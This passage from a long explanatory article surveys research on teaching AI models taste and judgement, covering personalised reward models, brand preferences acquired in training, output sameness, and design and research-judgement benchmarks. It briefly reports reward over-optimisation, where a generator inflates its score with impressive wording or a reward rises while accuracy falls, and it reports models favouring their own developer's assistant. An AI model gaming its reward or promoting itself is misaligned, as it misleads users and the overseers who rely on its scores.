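Fan and colleagues also let 20 researchers from medicine, statistics, quantum research and computer science explore proposals ranked by their personalised system and by a prompted model. The researchers did not know which system had promoted which proposal. When the rankings disagreed and one proposal attracted more interest, it was the personalised system's choice 68% of the time. Interest meant opening, refining or adopting a proposal, so this is some evidence that the system saved people from reading proposals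 they would not have cared about.

*TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), from November, used far more data from fewer people. Two PhD researchers and three language models each rated 2,000 machine-generated ideas. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then tested how well it predicted all five raters' preferences between pairs of new ideas. The table shows the percentage of pairs each reward model ordered correctly, leaving out one of the language models.

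| Whose preferences | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6 | 74.7 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| PhD 2 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 53.0 | 45.8 |
| Gemini | 71.1 | 60.3 | 91.9 | 91.3 |
| Claude Haiku | 71.7 | 60.0 | 90.7 | 91.7 |

Each PhD researcher's choices were best predicted by the reward model trained on their own ratings, but the model trained on the other researcher's ratings came within two points in one case and just over five in the other. The reward models trained on Gemini's and Haiku's ratings were almost interchangeable, and both predicted the researchers' choices poorly. Haiku's did worse than chance on PhD 2. The reward models trained on language models' ratings also had a summary of earlier research as input, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that the three language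 models on Tong and colleagues' panel chose the proposals that scientists would have chosen.

The researchers then used the reward models to train a small idea generator for each person. In blind comparisons with ideas from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from spring 2025, PhD 1 preferred their own generator's idea 19 times out of 30, and PhD 2 17 times out of 30. If both had chosen at random, they would have picked their own generators' ideas at least 36 times out of 60 about 8% of the time. The researchers did not test whether each person preferred their own generator to the other's, so a generator trained on either person's ratings might have pleased both.

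Gu and colleagues took precautions against over-optimisation. Before the reward model scored an idea, another model rewrote it in neutral language, so that the generator could not raise its score with impressive wording. A further model deducted points for ideas that misrepresented earlier research, repeated it, or were impractical, unimportant or incoherent. When the researchers removed these deductions and trained a generator mainly on the taste score, it lost 69 of 76 comparisons with the full version, even though the judge was the same language model whose taste the generator had learned.

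Both systems could save a researcher from reading dozens of weak proposals. But the people who taught them had to form their preferences first, and PhD 1 and PhD 2 each had to read 2,000 ideas to pass theirs on.

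## Recommendations and visual design: the taste models have by default

The two PhD researchers deliberately taught models their own preferences. Models also have preferences that nobody meant to teach them, which show up when a user asks for a recommendation without saying what they want.

Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 kinds of product, from soda to cloud computing, in *How Language Models Learn Taste*. When asked to name a brand of running shoe, models usually answer Nike. When asked to recommend one and then say which they would pick, they usually choose Brooks, a running specialist. The table shows how the answers changed as the question called for more judgement.

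| Question | Product types where the most common brand changed | Answers matching the brand that the model usually names |
|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 0 of 42 | 89% |
| Choose a brand | 6 of 42 | 73% |
| Recommend a brand | 16 of 42 | 57% |
| Recommend, then pick one | 26 of 42 | 31% |

In the last version, models switch from Chrome to Firefox, from Delta to Singapore Airlines and from WhatsApp to Signal. They name market leaders, but mostly pick smaller brands with a following among specialists or enthusiasts, along with a few premium brands such as Hermès. Different models also tend to give the same answer. The most common brand accounts for 76% of answers when models name one, and still accounts for 60–69% when they choose, recommend or pick one.

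Self-promotion explains little of this. Google's models recommended Chrome and Google's search engine less often than other models did, although Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models.

Brooks may be a good choice, and a salesperson in a running shop might suggest it too, but a good salesperson would first ask how far the customer runs and look at their feet. The models had no such information. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to web search, but it answered all 42 questions without searching.

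### Where the preference comes from

Parikh tested when models acquire these preferences, using three open models whose developer had released a copy after each stage of training. Parikh gave each copy lists of three brands, including the one that models usually name and the one they usually pick. Parikh then started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability that each brand would come next. Each list appeared in both orders because untrained models favour whatever comes first.

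The table covers the 26 product types where the two brands differ. It gives the probability of the usually picked brand when only those two are compared, and the change during preference optimisation, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Before post-training | After imitation learning | Change during preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
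| Olmo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

The final stage, reinforcement learning, left the probabilities roughly where they were.

Pretraining had already linked some brands to advice and others to fame. Before any post-training, Tulu completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. Preference optimisation then made the models more likely to recommend the brands linked to advice.

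It did so with almost no examples. Parikh searched the 260,000 preference pairs used to train Olmo 3 for requests for advice about the 26 product types. The brand that models usually pick came first in three of the chosen answers and one of the rejected ones. The effect extends beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, Olmo 3 7B gave pesto a probability of 5% before post-training, 27% after imitation learning and 67% after preference optimisation, while ketchup's probability fell from 72% to 6%.

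Labels about unrelated requests can have this effect because a label does not record the reason for a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, but Brown also comes first in the alphabet, and the standard Bradley–Terry model provides no basis for treating either explanation as more likely. Similarly, if the chosen answers in a dataset tend to sound like a well-informed enthusiast, a model might learn to answer like one on every subject, including shoes.

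Parikh suspects that this taste comes from the AI models that judge which answers are better. GPT-4o rated the answers in Tulu's preference data. When GPT-4o and the untrained Tulu favoured different brands, preference optimisation moved Tulu 8 points towards GPT-4o's choice, with an interval of 2 to 14.

This is weak support. Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. Most models also recommend the same brands, so a model that moves towards GPT-4o's top recommendation is usually moving towards that of most other models too, whatever the cause. A similar test on the two Olmo models, using the Qwen model that wrote many of their chosen answers, found no clear effect.

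The evidence about timing is stronger but incomplete. All three models come from one laboratory and share much of their training recipe. When Parikh had Olmo 3 7B write out its picks, the share for the favoured brand rose only from 34% to 36% during preference optimisation, then to 42% during reinforcement learning. If the suspicion about AI judges is right, though, a developer who never hires an expert still gives a model a definite taste taken from another model.

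### Everybody's second choice

Human judges can also push a model towards a single taste if the developer pools their preferences. Suppose a third of a design studio's clients like bold posters best, a third like ornate ones best and a third like playful ones best. Each group ranks clean posters second and is evenly split on which of the other two kinds comes third.

Clean posters are nobody's favourite, but they beat bold ones in the eyes of two groups out of three, and beat ornate and playful ones by the same margin. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, odds of 2 to 1 give clean posters a lead of ln 2, or about 0.69, over each of the others. If the starting model makes all four kinds equally often, the ideal solution described earlier gives

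share of clean posters = 2^(1/β) / (2^(1/β) + 3)

Clean posters rise from 25% of the output to 40% with β at 1, 57% with β at 0.5, and 99.7% with β at 0.1. Every client then gets an acceptable poster, but almost never the one they would have loved. A firm that hires designers partly to look different from its competitors would also get the same posters they do.

### How alike are models' answers?

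In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, then scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

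Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores had been compared only with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are around 0.1. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues, using a setting meant to increase variety, had found that 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request scored above 0.8. So the models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

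Counting ideas avoids the problem of scoring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, and 80.5% compared it to a river. That may partly reflect human habit, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. They tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

An earlier study, *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), counted exact words. When asked to pick any word, 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. In 28 of the 96 categories tested, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses, and models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same runner-up. It is hard to believe that nearly half of people would pick "serendipity" if asked for any word, though their answers would probably cluster too if they were asked to name a tree.

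Preference training explains only part of the loss of variety in models' answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and measured how much their answers varied in meaning. The finished Think version, which reasons before answering, kept 38% of the original variety, and the Instruct version, which answers directly, kept 34%. Nearly all of Think's loss came during imitation learning, which used answers from just two other models. Instruct was trained on more sources and lost less at that stage, but preference optimisation removed a further 23% of the original variety. Versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept 93%.

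Some of that variety wasn't worth keeping, because wrong answers differ more than right ones do. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss of variety came from correct answers becoming more alike. In creative writing, there is a trade-off between variety and quality. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, although their variety had fallen by 63%. The versions trained only with reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety but won only about half their comparisons.

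Fortier, Chen and West (2026) found in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that imitation learning could reveal and amplify sameness but not introduce it. They also found that the right prompt could make a model with no post-training repeat itself as a finished model does. These results fit Parikh's finding that Tulu already favoured Firefox when giving advice, and they suggest that changing the judges would not remove all of the sameness.

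### Getting variety back

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings on 12 topics. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that prompt, a measure of how many different directions the answers varied in rose from 44 to 120, but the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The most common idea's share of the answers that the researchers' labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were better.

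Training on more varied examples can also help. Olmo's Instruct version began as a copy of the Think version, taken after the Think version's imitation learning. Further training on answers from more sources then restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. Karouzos and colleagues also switched off the Think models' reasoning, which made their answers less accurate but no more varied.

A designer needs more than variety, however, because an unusual poster still has to suit the client. A developer might therefore do better to learn what each person likes than to pool preferences. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) had 20 professional designers each judge the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens. Two designers agreed 62% of the time on average, with an agreement score of 0.25 after correcting for chance. Asked for their reasons, the designers differed over how much information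 a screen should hold, whether it should be dark or light, and whether large pictures added warmth or got in the way.

Peng and colleagues then trained models to predict these choices. A model trained on one designer's choices predicted that designer's choices better than a model trained on everyone's, even though the latter had 20 times as much data. In the study of quantum researchers, personal data added almost nothing, but each researcher supplied only 15 choices, compared with 360 per designer here.

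People can also correct a model's guesses about why they chose something. Wojtowicz and colleagues ran experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 participants each. After each choice, their system showed participants the preference it had inferred, such as a liking for emotional films, and let them edit it. The edits made its predictions of later choices more accurate. This helps only with preferences that people recognise when they see them in words, but recognising a preference is easier than describing one's taste from nothing.

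### Comparing image models with award winners

Predicting which screen a designer will prefer is easier than designing a good one. *DesignTaste* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested image models on 403 design briefs based on award-winning work. Of these works, 100 were posters from a competition for Germany, Austria and Switzerland, and 303 came from the ADC Annual Awards, which cover fields such as packaging, books and illustration. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote each brief, giving the work's subject and purpose but leaving its appearance open.

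Six image models each made one image per brief. GPT-6.1 Sol scored these images and the winning designs one at a time, without being told which was which. It judged theme, originality, organisation, aesthetics and finish, with originality counting for 30% of the total. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Source | Posters, overall | Posters, originality | ADC, overall | ADC, originality |
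|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-winning works | 78.3 | 77.2 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
| ArtArk | 79.6 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 75.8 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 75.8 | 63.6 | 79.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 75.1 | 62.9 | 79.5 | 73.3 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.2 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | 74.7 | 61.5 | 78.1 | 70.7 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 72.4 | 61.8 | 72.6 | 65.3 |

Originality was the only quality on which all six models scored below the winners in both collections. For posters, all six scored above the winners on organisation. If these scores are taken at face value, the models can arrange a poster better than a prizewinning designer but have less original ideas.

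The scores are only as reliable as the judge, and some look odd. One brief asked for a poster announcing a swimming parade on Vienna's Danube Canal. The winning poster scored 67, and all six models scored higher. The professional jury may have admired something that GPT-6.1 Sol missed. Designers sometimes make a poster hard to read on purpose, and the judge may have favoured tidy layouts despite its instructions to allow for experiments. Chen and colleagues did not have designers check its scores.

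The comparison also put the winners at a disadvantage. Their designers had worked to the original commissions, but the judge scored the work against reconstructed briefs. It saw only the first picture on each award page, which might show a single detail of a book or package.

ArtArk's first place should be treated with particular caution. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and its research institute in Shenzhen, keep the benchmark's code in a GitHub account called ArtArk-AI. The shared name suggests a tie between the benchmark and its top-scoring system, but does not establish who owns the system or whether the researchers helped to build it. Someone independent should check both points and repeat the test before anyone relies on the result. ArtArk's lead over the winners is also small, and it disappears if originality counts for more than about 36% of the total for the ADC works,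 or 43% for posters.

The originality result is less suspect, since it goes against ArtArk as well. But the winners are among the best designs of their year, so an ordinary professional's work might also have scored below them. The test does not show whether a typical client would get a more original poster from a designer than from a model.

### What designers see when they judge blind

A study could answer that question by having professional designers compare human and AI work on the same briefs without knowing which was which. The closest studies compare AI models only with one another. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten designers with 4–10 years' experience ranked images from four models identified only by code names. They worked in two groups of five and judged qualities such as typography, colour and mood separately. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) covers more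 kinds of work, including video and web pages, from first ideas to refinement.

The designers in Zhu and colleagues' study agreed with one another more than chance would predict, but only moderately. Their agreement was closer to the level seen when people judge food and films than to the level seen when they judge the quality of photographs. The designers agreed about twice as strongly on typography and the placement of elements as on colour harmony.

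These rankings are a reason to doubt automated judges of design. Zhu and colleagues tested nine existing systems, and none agreed with the majority of designers more than 55% of the time. A small model trained on the designers' own choices got 61% of comparisons right, while a single designer would get about 74% right. GPT-6.1 Sol was not among the nine and may be a better judge, but Chen and colleagues' study offers no evidence that it is.

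### How a test of taste can mislead

Even a test based on expert judgment can measure the wrong thing. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot of TasteBench, made by the company Chance AI. Three experts chose the better one in each of 250 pairs of posters, brand designs, books and technical work. A model passes if it picks the same one.

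The people who assembled the pairs had usually put the better item first, so a program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6%. The filenames also revealed answers, and a program that read only the filenames scored 91.2%.

Wu and colleagues tested five AI models on pairs whose order they had shuffled, so that always choosing the first item would have scored about 47%. The models scored between 94.8% and 97.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 got 95.6%, the same score that the program that chose without looking at the items had got on the unshuffled pairs. Someone who didn't know about the shuffling couldn't tell from the scores which of the two had any judgement.

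Shuffling did not make the pairs harder. All five models got every book, brand and technology pair right. Even a model with crude taste might do that if one item in each pair was obviously bad, and the experts had been unanimous on all of those pairs. The models differed only on the visual pairs, where they scored from 84% to 91%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a category where every model gets full marks should count as unmeasured rather than solved.

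They recommend shuffling the order when building a test, removing clues from filenames, and publishing the scores of such simple programs beside those of the models. DesignTaste avoids the order problem because its judge sees one image at a time. It would still benefit from a similar check, such as scoring some neat, legible posters with no idea behind them. If those scored well, the judge would be rewarding neatness.

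TasteBench also planned to drop any pair on which fewer than 60% of the experts agreed. With three experts and two options, at least two experts (67%) always agree, so the rule could not remove anything. It would matter in a harder test, which needs a larger panel and closer pairs. But Peng and colleagues found that designers often disagree about close pairs. Dropping the disputed pairs would make the test easy again, while keeping them would penalize a model for agreeing with the minority.

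## Research and engineering decisions: learning from outcomes

Researchers and engineers learn whether a decision was right more often than designers do, because an experiment succeeds or fails and a program passes its tests or breaks, while no later event proves who was right in a disagreement about a poster. In research and engineering, AI developers can therefore use hindsight labels, which record which of two decisions was better once both outcomes are known. A model trained on these labels could develop better judgement than the people whose work it learned from, which is much harder to achieve by imitation.

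### Where imitation stops

If π(y | x) is the probability a model gives to an expert's action y in situation x, imitation learning lowers the average of

loss = -log π(y | x)

This formula doesn't depend on whether y was a good idea. Suppose that after a puzzling result, experienced researchers change their method 70% of the time and repeat the experiment 30% of the time. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model copies those proportions. If repeating the experiment is usually wiser, a model that repeats it 90% of the time chooses better than the researchers, but its average loss is 1.64, so training pushes it back towards their habits.

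The more exactly a model matches its examples, the closer the expected quality of its work comes to their average. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this the bounded-learning effect. A developer can raise the average by keeping only the best examples, but someone has to identify them. Averaging over many experts can cancel their individual mistakes, as it did in chess, but not a habit that most of them share.

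A model can also copy an expert's manner without the competence behind it. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained several small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. In blind comparisons, crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on a broad mix of ChatGPT's answers did not improve results on tests of factual knowledge and coding, and some scores fell. When asked how one learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitator gave a confident introduction and a neat list of differences, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong.

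Imitation worked much better when the training examples resembled the test questions. Training a model on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions about Wikipedia topics brought it close to ChatGPT's accuracy on similar questions.

Those imitators started from models that were weak by today's standards. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, is more favourable about good examples. Some examples extend what a model can do by showing it steps it would not reliably have found by itself. Others mainly change its style or which of its existing answers it prefers.

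Even good expert records contain few examples of how to recover from beginners' mistakes, because experts rarely make them. A model trained on these records that makes a mistake early in a long task may then face a situation that its training data didn't cover, and make another. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these compounding errors among the weaknesses that language models share with much older imitation methods. If a model has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it cannot recover from, it will get through 100 steps only 37% of the time.

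### Replacing the expert's choice with the result

Training on outcomes can require only a small change to the formula. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to compare two ideas for reaching a research goal. They minimised

loss = -log P(y | g, hA, hB)

Here g is the goal, hA and hB describe the two ideas, and y records which idea scored better on a benchmark. This is the imitation formula with the result in place of the expert's choice. Suppose repeating the puzzling experiment is the better choice 80% of the time. The loss is now lowest when the model gives repeating a probability of 80%, and a model that always picks the more likely option is right 80% of the time. Researchers who repeat 30% of their experiments, but can't tell which ones need it, are right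 38% of the time.

Mule and colleagues took their results from public leaderboards. After training on 10,619 pairs of ideas, the model picked the better idea in 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that explained its reasoning before answering scored 71.35%.

In an earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published AI papers and let it search older papers. Its accuracy at predicting outcomes for newer ideas rose from about 51% to 77%. The team then asked 25 researchers to judge 45 pairs on topics they knew, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the trained system was right on 64.4%.

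On so few pairs, the system got 29 right and the researchers got 22. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best-performing researcher on each topic, the researchers' score was 27, two fewer than the system's. But the system faced a stricter rule than the researchers, because it had to give the same answer with the ideas in either order. Overall, the researchers did no better than chance, though they had published an average of 19 papers each. They had probably seen the results of far fewer than 6,000 comparisons in their careers.

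Papers usually report that their own new idea performed better, so a model comparing two ideas might learn only to identify the newer one. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that the system was about as accurate when the older idea had performed better.

Reinforcement learning can also use outcomes, if a program can check the final result. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook based on failed training runs, Verma (2026) describes this as teaching judgement with a program as the scorer, whereas preference training teaches taste with a learned judge as the scorer. Over-optimisation can still occur. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

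A model also learns nothing from a pass-or-fail reward until some of its attempts succeed. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that when the reward depends only on the final result, a model may in the worst case need exponentially many attempts to improve much on its starting point. Experts' examples can help the model reach its first successes, after which it can learn from outcomes.

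### TasteVal: who needs fewer experiments?

Research involves more than predicting which of two ideas will win. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. The benchmark, published in October, provides the problem, so it tests only the last two abilities.

TasteVal separates judgement from programming skill by dividing the work between two agents. The Researcher, the model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher never sees the code. The Researcher can use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours of computing over at most 120 hours.

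The eight tasks are secret, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they had left out. The Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, drawn from unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A small model trains on the selection, and its score weights every language equally. The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving Zulu an equal share would mean repeating every Zulu page more than four times. The Researcher has to work out whether that repetition helps and which pages are spam.

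For comparison, 24 experts did the same tasks with the same Coder and the same limits. They had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read about the subject for 4–16 hours before starting. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

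The main measure is the compute multiplier:

multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score / model's computing time to reach the same score

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower final score. If the expert finishes after 40 hours and the model had passed the expert's score after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes after 40 hours with a lower score, which the expert had passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the results with a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 and 1 on two tasks average to 2. For the newest models, they first compare them with Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result.

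Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At that rate it would need about 17 hours to get as far as the best expert got in 40. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 1.72 and GPT-6 Astra 1.60, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better than the experts. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ a lot between tasks.

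Opus 5.5 was faster than the experts, but its final solutions were, on average, not much better than the best expert's. They averaged 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately poor solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1. Each attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no clear acceleration.

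The experts still had one better habit. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was luck. The models also didn't get ahead by being original. An AI classifier sorted 540 of their chosen solutions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, although it found none among the experts' solutions either.

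### Taste-Bench: one choice, no second try

TasteVal lets a model try something, see the score and try again. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests single decisions instead. Its benchmark, Taste-Bench, has 502 questions, each taken from the record of an AI agent at work. The model reads the task and everything the agent did up to a certain point, then chooses between two directions without seeing what happened next.

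In one record, an agent had to repair a language model after somebody had corrupted its embeddings, the numbers it uses to represent each token. The agent had just found that these numbers were about half their expected size. It could retrain them and leave the rest of the model unchanged, or multiply them all by a constant and search for the best value of that constant. Retraining cut the model's error measure from about 10.5 to 7.4, while the best rescaling only reached 10.1, even though rescaling looked like the natural next step given what the agent had just found.

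Pan and colleagues found such forks where two attempts at the same task had gone in different directions and one had succeeded, or where a single agent had failed in one direction and then succeeded in another. The records came from 2,677 attempts at software tasks and 1,132 at AI research tasks.

An outcome can depend on luck or careless execution as well as on the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed the questions, therefore had to reject any fork where a crash or a typing error explained the difference in outcomes. Four other models then checked each question. Pan and colleagues dropped a question if all four picked the labeled answer from the wording of the two options alone, and kept it only if all four picked that answer after reading the full record. About one in nine proposed forks survived.

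They also had two people review 100 questions, including some that the filters had removed. After reading what had happened, the reviewers agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 cases where they had a clear preference. This shows that the labels match the outcomes, but not that anyone could have known the answers in advance.

Each model answered each question twice, with the two options in opposite orders, and got credit only if both answers were right, so random guessing would score 25%. The best of the 14 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7%, and GPT-5.5 scored 59.5%. Sol got about 65% of individual answers right, compared with 50% for random guessing.

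Accuracy depended heavily on when the deciding evidence appeared, as judged by GPT-5.5. The table gives the average for all 14 models.

| What it takes to see which direction is better | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the record | 158 | 62.3% |
| Weighing up hints already in the record | 219 | 42.9% |
| The first result after the decision | 56 | 31.5% |
| A completed check or substantial further work | 69 | 21.0% |

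In the last group, the models did no better than guessing. More reasoning did not help. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting changed its overall score by 0.2 points. The same change raised the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 2.2 points, which could be chance. Both models already spent the most reasoning on the questions they were worst at. If the evidence that would settle a question does not exist yet, a model cannot find it by thinking longer about the record, but experience of how similar decisions turned out might still help.

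### Training on hindsight

Pan and colleagues tried to supply that experience to Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model. They showed the question and the better direction to one copy of the model, the teacher, which wrote out its reasoning. They then trained a second copy, the student, to give each token of that reasoning the same probability as the teacher did, while seeing only the question. Kleine Buening and colleagues used a similar method with chatbot users' complaints, but here the teacher's extra information is an outcome.

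The experiment used the 390 software questions, split so that no model was tested on a task it had trained on. The share of questions the student answered correctly in both orders rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Claude Opus 5 scored 46.7% on the same questions.

The next experiment tested whether better choices lead to better work. The student chose a direction at 98 known forks in 41 software tasks outside its training data, and chose correctly at 77. Pan and colleagues turned its choices into written advice and gave this to an untrained copy of the same model, which then attempted the tasks. The copy's success rate was 14.6% without advice and 33.7% with it. Advice that was right about every fork raised the rate to 39.0%, so the student's advice produced nearly 80% of the gain that fully correct advice did.

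These gains are large, but the experiment gave the student a lot of help. Earlier attempts at the same tasks had already shown the important decisions and the two options for each. On a new task, an agent would first have to notice such a decision. The advice also included an instruction for the agent to test its work before submitting it, which may have raised the success rate by itself. Pan and colleagues do not report a trial with advice from the untrained model, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from training.

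### Why the two results differ

One benchmark suggests that a model has better research judgement than experts, and the other suggests that the best models fail two questions in five. Some of the difference comes from timing, because Taste-Bench appeared in September and did not include Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra. But the three models tested on both benchmarks also rank in a different order on each.

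| Model | Taste-Bench | TasteVal multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.7% | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) |
| GPT-5.5 | 59.5% | 0.47 (0.24–1.11) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) |

The intervals overlap, and the two teams used somewhat different settings, so the order may not mean much. Still, the tests seem to measure different abilities.

Feedback is probably the most important difference. In TasteVal, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per attempt, and scoring a solution usually took less than ten minutes. Someone who picks the better of two directions 60% of the time, and soon finds out when the choice was wrong, needs 1.4 tries on average. If they discover the mistake only after the money has run out, they fail 40% of the time.

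Two of Jaffe and Sherburn's other experiments support this explanation. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description and the results so far. The best models' errors were only about halfway between the error from always predicting no change and the lowest error that random variation allows. So models can run a project well without predicting much of what each experiment will show.

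In the other experiment, the models worked on four tasks without seeing their scores or being told how they would be graded. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts Opus was compared with could see their scores. But most real research is closer to this version, because researchers usually have to work out whether they are making progress.

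Taste-Bench's questions are also unusually hard, because Pan and colleagues removed the easiest ones and many of the rest come from decisions that an agent had got wrong. Unlike TasteVal, Taste-Bench compares models with perfect hindsight instead of with people. Pan and colleagues don't report how often people choose the better direction, so an experienced engineer might score above or below 59.7%.

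### When nobody can check the answer

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tests the choice of what to study in political science, which neither benchmark does. Hall and Myers asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with a question and a design for answering it. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals, without knowing their source, with condensed versions of highly cited papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist and Hall's former adviser.

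GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, but most models released in 2026 won more often than they lost. The models' questions mostly lost to his, though the human graders did not agree consistently about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the models lack a sense of what matters or whether question quality is too vague for anyone to aim at.

Research designs can have recognised faults, such as comparing states that adopted a policy with states that differ in many other ways. But the value of a research question may become clear only after decades, if at all, so developers have to rely on opinion to judge it. Anthropic looked for cases on which researchers agree when it built a benchmark of AI safety proposals, yet it estimates that researchers would match its labels only 77% of the time.

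Another substitute is to see what a field does next. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. This test has the same limit as imitation, because a proposal better than anything the field published would score badly.

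### Which professions find out soon enough?

Software and machine learning suit this kind of training because results arrive within minutes or hours and an agent can attempt the same task many times. Doctors and barristers cannot repeat a case under the same conditions, so training on their outcomes has to separate the effect of one decision from everything else that differed between cases.

Learning from outcomes takes a lot of cases. Suppose one approach succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%. Detecting the difference reliably takes about 1,560 attempts at each. A large online shop testing two versions of a page could collect them in an afternoon. A law firm with 50 suitable cases a year would need more than 60 years, and the law would change during that time, so the early cases might no longer be a good guide.

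Online advertising and pricing therefore belong with software, at least when the aim is an immediate sale. So does customer support, because the firm soon knows whether a chat solved the problem. In medicine, an emergency doctor sees within the hour whether a drug has lowered a patient's blood pressure, while a cancer specialist may wait years to learn whether a treatment prevented a relapse. Book editors wait a year or more for sales figures, which also depend on the cover and the publicity. A lawyer may never find out whether a clause was well drafted, because most contracts never lead to a dispute.

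The same job can involve some decisions whose results appear quickly and others whose results take much longer. Data on which edits Cursor users keep, for example, can soon help identify code that fails, but not code that will be hard to maintain. A model trained on the earliest feedback could become very good at the first kind of decision and learn little about the second.

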